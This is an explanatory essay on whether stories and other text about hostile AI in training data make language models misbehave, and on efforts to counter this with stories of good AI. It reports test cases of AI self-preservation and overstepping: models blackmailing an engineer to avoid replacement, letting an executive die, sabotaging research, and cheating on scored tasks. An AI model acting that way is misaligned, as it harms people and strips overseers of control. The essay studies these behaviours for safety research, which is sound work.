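In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict how a text continues. Suppose that in a story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story well, the model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) therefore compares a language model to an author with a huge cast of characters. Later training picks out and refines one character, the helpful assistant that people talk to. The model soon learns that this assistant is an AI, so the other AIs in its training text are an obvious guide to how the assistant might behave.

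Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. They began its private reasoning for it with an unfinished sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", the goal of the runaway machine in Bostrom's thought experiment. The researchers think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training rewarded an interest in paperclips. Because they had supplied the premise that the model had a secret goal, its answer shows where it gets its idea of a sinister AI, but not that it has a sinister goal.

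In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (March 2025), the AI researcher Alex Turner hypothesised that text describing badly behaved AI makes the models that learn from it behave badly. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment. Researchers call an AI system misaligned when its behaviour departs from what its makers intended in ways that matter morally or for safety. The hypothesis applies to blog posts, news and safety research as well as fiction.

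Later training should override most of what a model learns from stories about AI, because developers reward the assistant for being helpful and honest. But it may not do so in situations the training never covered. An assistant that has learned to chat politely may have had no practice running a company's email account, and may do what AIs in stories usually do in that situation.

### The blackmail tests

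In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in roughly that situation. It placed the model in an invented company and let it read emails showing that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the model's only two real options were to accept replacement or threaten to expose the affair.

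Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. In a more extreme test, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die when the executive both threatened to replace them and opposed their goal.

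These figures come from tests, not ordinary use. According to Nolan, Anthropic said it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and called the test with the emergency alert "extremely contrived". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) adds that the company had not seen blackmail outside its tests.

The plot also closely resembles HAL's, since both computers learn of a plan to disconnect them and act first. If models imitate fictional AIs, we would expect them to do so in a scenario like this, but the resemblance doesn't show that they did.

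### Training models on different accounts of AI

A direct way to test Turner's hypothesis is to train several models from scratch and vary only the text about AI in their training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards, but each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

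The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For the second model, they used lists of words to remove nearly everything about AI, along with hostile descriptions of other non-human intelligent beings. This filter flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining text. They trained the third and fourth models on the ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. In the third model's documents, AIs in high-stakes situations chose the bad action, and in the fourth model's they chose the good one. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries.

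The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, and recorded how often it predicted that an AI assistant would choose the bad one. In one scenario, based on *AI 2027*, an AI chooses whether to build a successor that is loyal to its developers or one that is secretly loyal to itself. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of scenarios. The second set came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents to match it.

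| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The accounts of good AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions they had not covered. The accounts of bad AI had a small effect on the questions they covered and none on the others. Each question had two options, so a model that answered at random would choose the bad one half the time, and even the 51 per cent is close to chance.

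The result for the second model is also hard to interpret. Removing text about AI reduced the bad choices, which suggests that something in ordinary web text was making them more common. But the filter removed friendly and neutral text about AI along with hostile text, and fiction along with news and research, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered.

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training in how to be a helpful assistant. When the instructions also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the default model still made the bad choice 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the model trained on accounts of good AI. The model trained on extra accounts of bad AI now did better than the default one. The researchers suggest that training on many examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to recognise and remove in later training. If so,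 stories about dangerous computers might even be slightly useful. The timing also seems to matter, because when the researchers added accounts of bad AI only near the end of the first stage, some of the harm survived the later training.

Each version was expensive to train, so the team did not repeat the runs to see how much the results varied by chance. A difference of 36 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of six might be. The models were also too weak for realistic tests that require acting over many steps, so the scores measure what a model predicts an AI would choose, not what the model does when it is able to act.

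Later work has also been more cautious about the effects of stories in which AI behaves well. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested models of up to 110 billion parameters, adding up to a billion tokens of documents about good behaviour between pretraining and the later stages. The documents could influence a model's motives in simple cases where the later training was ambiguous. But when the researchers wanted a model to follow several rules, it reliably learned only those demonstrated somewhere in its training. They concluded that public evidence was not enough to show that the method could solve the central difficulties of making powerful AI safe.

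### "Teaching Claude Why"

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers returned to the blackmail tests in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They asked whether training after pretraining had accidentally encouraged the bad behaviour or merely failed to prevent it, and concluded that it had mostly failed to prevent it. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' training in good conduct had consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests had a model acting alone and using tools such as email. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar setting, the model treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and continued the story based on what it had learned in pretraining.

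In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude, though it misbehaved fairly often under its own name too. This suggests that its training in good conduct influenced how it played a character called Claude more than how it played other characters. The test doesn't show where the other characters' bad behaviour came from.

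Kutasov and his team then tried changing the model's predictions about AIs in general. They had a language model write stories about AIs that act according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The stories were not about blackmail and did not resemble the tests. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories, before a round of ordinary chat training, significantly reduced the rate of bad behaviour. Training on a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

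About 12,000 of the stories described what the AI was thinking as it set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these to the other documents reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the measure. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know what made the stories work. They think the attention to psychological health matters, but any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work just as well.

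Stories weren't the most efficient remedy. The team first tried examples in which an assistant resisted temptations very like those in the tests, which reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the assistant's moral reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and adding more of these examples lowered it to about 1 per cent. The team then got the same improvement with far less text by using conversations in which the person had the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Learning why blackmail is wrong seems to have helped more than examples of another AI refraining from it.

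According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. This is partly because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the tests. In situations unlike the tests, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models. The blackmail test also does not cover other harmful behaviour, such as Mythos 5's attack on a real software project.

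### Did science fiction cause the blackmail?

When Anthropic announced this work, it said the source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) turned this into a claim about fiction. The headline had some basis, because according to the technical post, the model most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. But the post describes no experiment that tested this explanation.

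The success of the good stories is weak evidence that bad ones caused the bad behaviour, because a large amount of text about admirable AIs might improve a model's behaviour whatever the cause. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a critical essay on an online forum, makes this objection. ("Hyperstition" means an idea that makes itself true.) In the comments, its author gives two other explanations that fit the same results. The model may have drawn on stories about human blackmailers and cast itself as the employee about to lose his job. Or later training on difficult tasks may have given it a weak drive for power, and blackmail may have been the obvious way to act on it.

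The first alternative has since gained some support. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on 6,000 stories about human characters, who were helpful in one set and dismissive in another. The assistant took on the characters' traits, more strongly when they resembled it. If stories about people can change an assistant, a model might learn to blackmail from an ordinary thriller. The test also practically invites blackmail, because the model finds evidence of an affair in the email of the person about to shut it down, and any regular reader of thrillers would notice that this detail is there only to be used.

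The reasons the models gave do not show whether they were repeating ideas from fiction. In one version of the test, the instructions gave the AI the goal of serving American interests. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model reasoning that decommissioning would stop it from serving those interests, and that using the affair was the most effective way to prevent this. A model could have reached this argument from the instructions alone, or repeated it because so many fictional computers have made it.

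A commenter on the forum defended Anthropic by distinguishing what caused the behaviour from what best corrected it. Stories in the style of pretraining text changed the model's behaviour even after later training, so what a model learns in pretraining clearly can matter in these tests, even though a different remedy worked better. The reply is fair, and the critic accepts that models learn from the characters they read about. But the reply supports only the broad claim that the behaviour came from something in pretraining, which could be almost anything people have written.

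Neither Tice's team nor Anthropic's separated the effect of fiction about hostile AI from that of other text. To do that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models, each with one kind of text removed: fiction about hostile AI, news and forum posts, safety research, or stories of human blackmail. They would then run the blackmail test on all of them. Until somebody does this, it is reasonable to think that text about AI contributes to how models behave, but the claim that novels and films account for much of that contribution is a guess.

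Others doubt that pretraining matters much. AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, was told that publishing such a scenario could help it come true. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that later training has much more influence. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model was trained on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats on tasks by exploiting flaws in how they are scored. The model then cheated more, but even simple further training on its behaviour removed most of the effect. Tice's results are mixed evidence for the group's view, because the benefit of the good accounts lasted through later training but the harm from the bad accounts, when spread through the whole of pretraining, did not.

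### Stories written for machines

Several people have concluded that models need better stories. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) likens AI companies to bad parents. He says people give children stories that encourage hope and generosity, but have given their models thousands of scary bedtime stories in which the machines turn on everyone. He calls for more attention to the "imagination diet" of both models and people.

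The comparison with children's stories assumes a causal claim that the experiments have not established. It also makes those stories sound gentler than they are, since plenty of them contain wolves and wicked stepmothers. Similarly, many of the documents that worked best for Tice and colleagues described an AI that considered a harmful action before rejecting it. The researchers think this may be why adding accounts of good behaviour worked so much better than removing text, which left the model with almost no examples of how an AI should act when a lot is at stake.

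Aaron Silverbook runs a project that produces stories about kind AIs in bulk. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he says a $5,000 grant helped pay to generate about a billion tokens of them. The first batch, which he describes in *Silicon Morality Plays*, consists of 5,000 machine-written novels that mostly retell old plots with a kind AI added. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful artificial companion that does not turn evil later in the story. Silverbook borrowed the plots because models that invented their own were bad at stopping at the right point.

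To avoid the reputation of AI, the second batch contains 40,000 stories about an invented kind of angelic being that is always good to people, in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. The plan was to train a model on these stories and then tell it that it was one of these beings. Some of Anthropic's principles were awkward to turn into stories. A story about minimising the risk of human extinction, for instance, seemed to need a cartoonish villain.

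Tice's team tried both kinds of story and found them much less effective than the short, direct accounts of AIs making good decisions. This is the only part of the study that tests fiction by itself, and it tests only fiction that portrays good behaviour. When told that it was one of the angelic beings, the model made fewer bad choices than the default model. But the researchers had also filtered this model's training text, and filtering alone had reduced bad choices by about a third, so the stories may account for little of the improvement.

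The team suggests that novels spend most of their words on scenery, plot and other characters, and that a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from *Huckleberry Finn* to a decision about shutting down a power station. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because its models were much larger and because the narrator explained the AI's reasons. The two groups also used different tests, so nobody can yet say which difference mattered.

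*Special Persona Training*, the project's second progress report, calls the result mildly positive but is more pessimistic than before about using fiction to teach character. It says the stories are probably not nearly repetitive enough to train a model well, though they are already far too repetitive for people to enjoy. As a next step, it proposes something closer to *CocoMelon*, a cartoon for toddlers.

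### Should writers change what they write?

The figures give an individual writer little reason to stop writing dark stories about AI for fear of making real AI dangerous. A novel of 100,000 words comes to roughly 130,000 tokens, or about one part in four million of the text that Tice's small models read. The researchers added the equivalent of some 40,000 such novels about badly behaved AI, which produced a rise of six points on one set of questions and none on the other. AI Futures Project likewise calls its own scenario a drop in the ocean.

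A famous story influences a language model more than its length suggests, because reviews, jokes and forum arguments repeat it for decades. *The Terminator* must appear in the training text many thousands of times. Nobody can know in advance which new story will become as famous.

AI companies are in a much better position to act than writers. They choose what goes into the training text and what stays out, and they can have a model write millions of accounts of good behaviour. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* argues that if a company built a dangerous AI out of stories, the company would be responsible for the danger, not the writers. This seems right, especially since most writers never agreed to take part. IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors who said it had used their books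 without permission or payment.

It is less obvious what companies should leave out. The same essay weakly favours removing Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" from pretraining, since little good can come of a model practising AM's lines, but it favours keeping the arguments for why a machine might seek power. It argues that removing them probably would not help, because a sufficiently intelligent machine could work them out for itself and could probably find the missing text online. People also need those arguments, because a public that avoided the subject for fear of teaching machines would find it harder to notice a real danger.

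Writers may still want to try something new for the sake of their human readers. Some of them, like the students in Budapest, can picture a war with robots far more easily than a good life with them. *Machining Friction*, an essay by an educator and AI researcher, argues for protecting the variety of imagined futures from dogma and cliché. Large numbers of machine-written stories in which every AI is kind could threaten that variety as much as more stories about killer robots would.

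Marks and colleagues mention some traits they would like Claude to have that fiction rarely portrays, such as being comfortable with being switched off, living without lasting memories, or cooperating with many copies of oneself. These are interesting subjects for a novelist whether or not a language model is ever trained on the result. Murderbot's story is neither cheerful nor safe, and a story about these traits would not have to be either.
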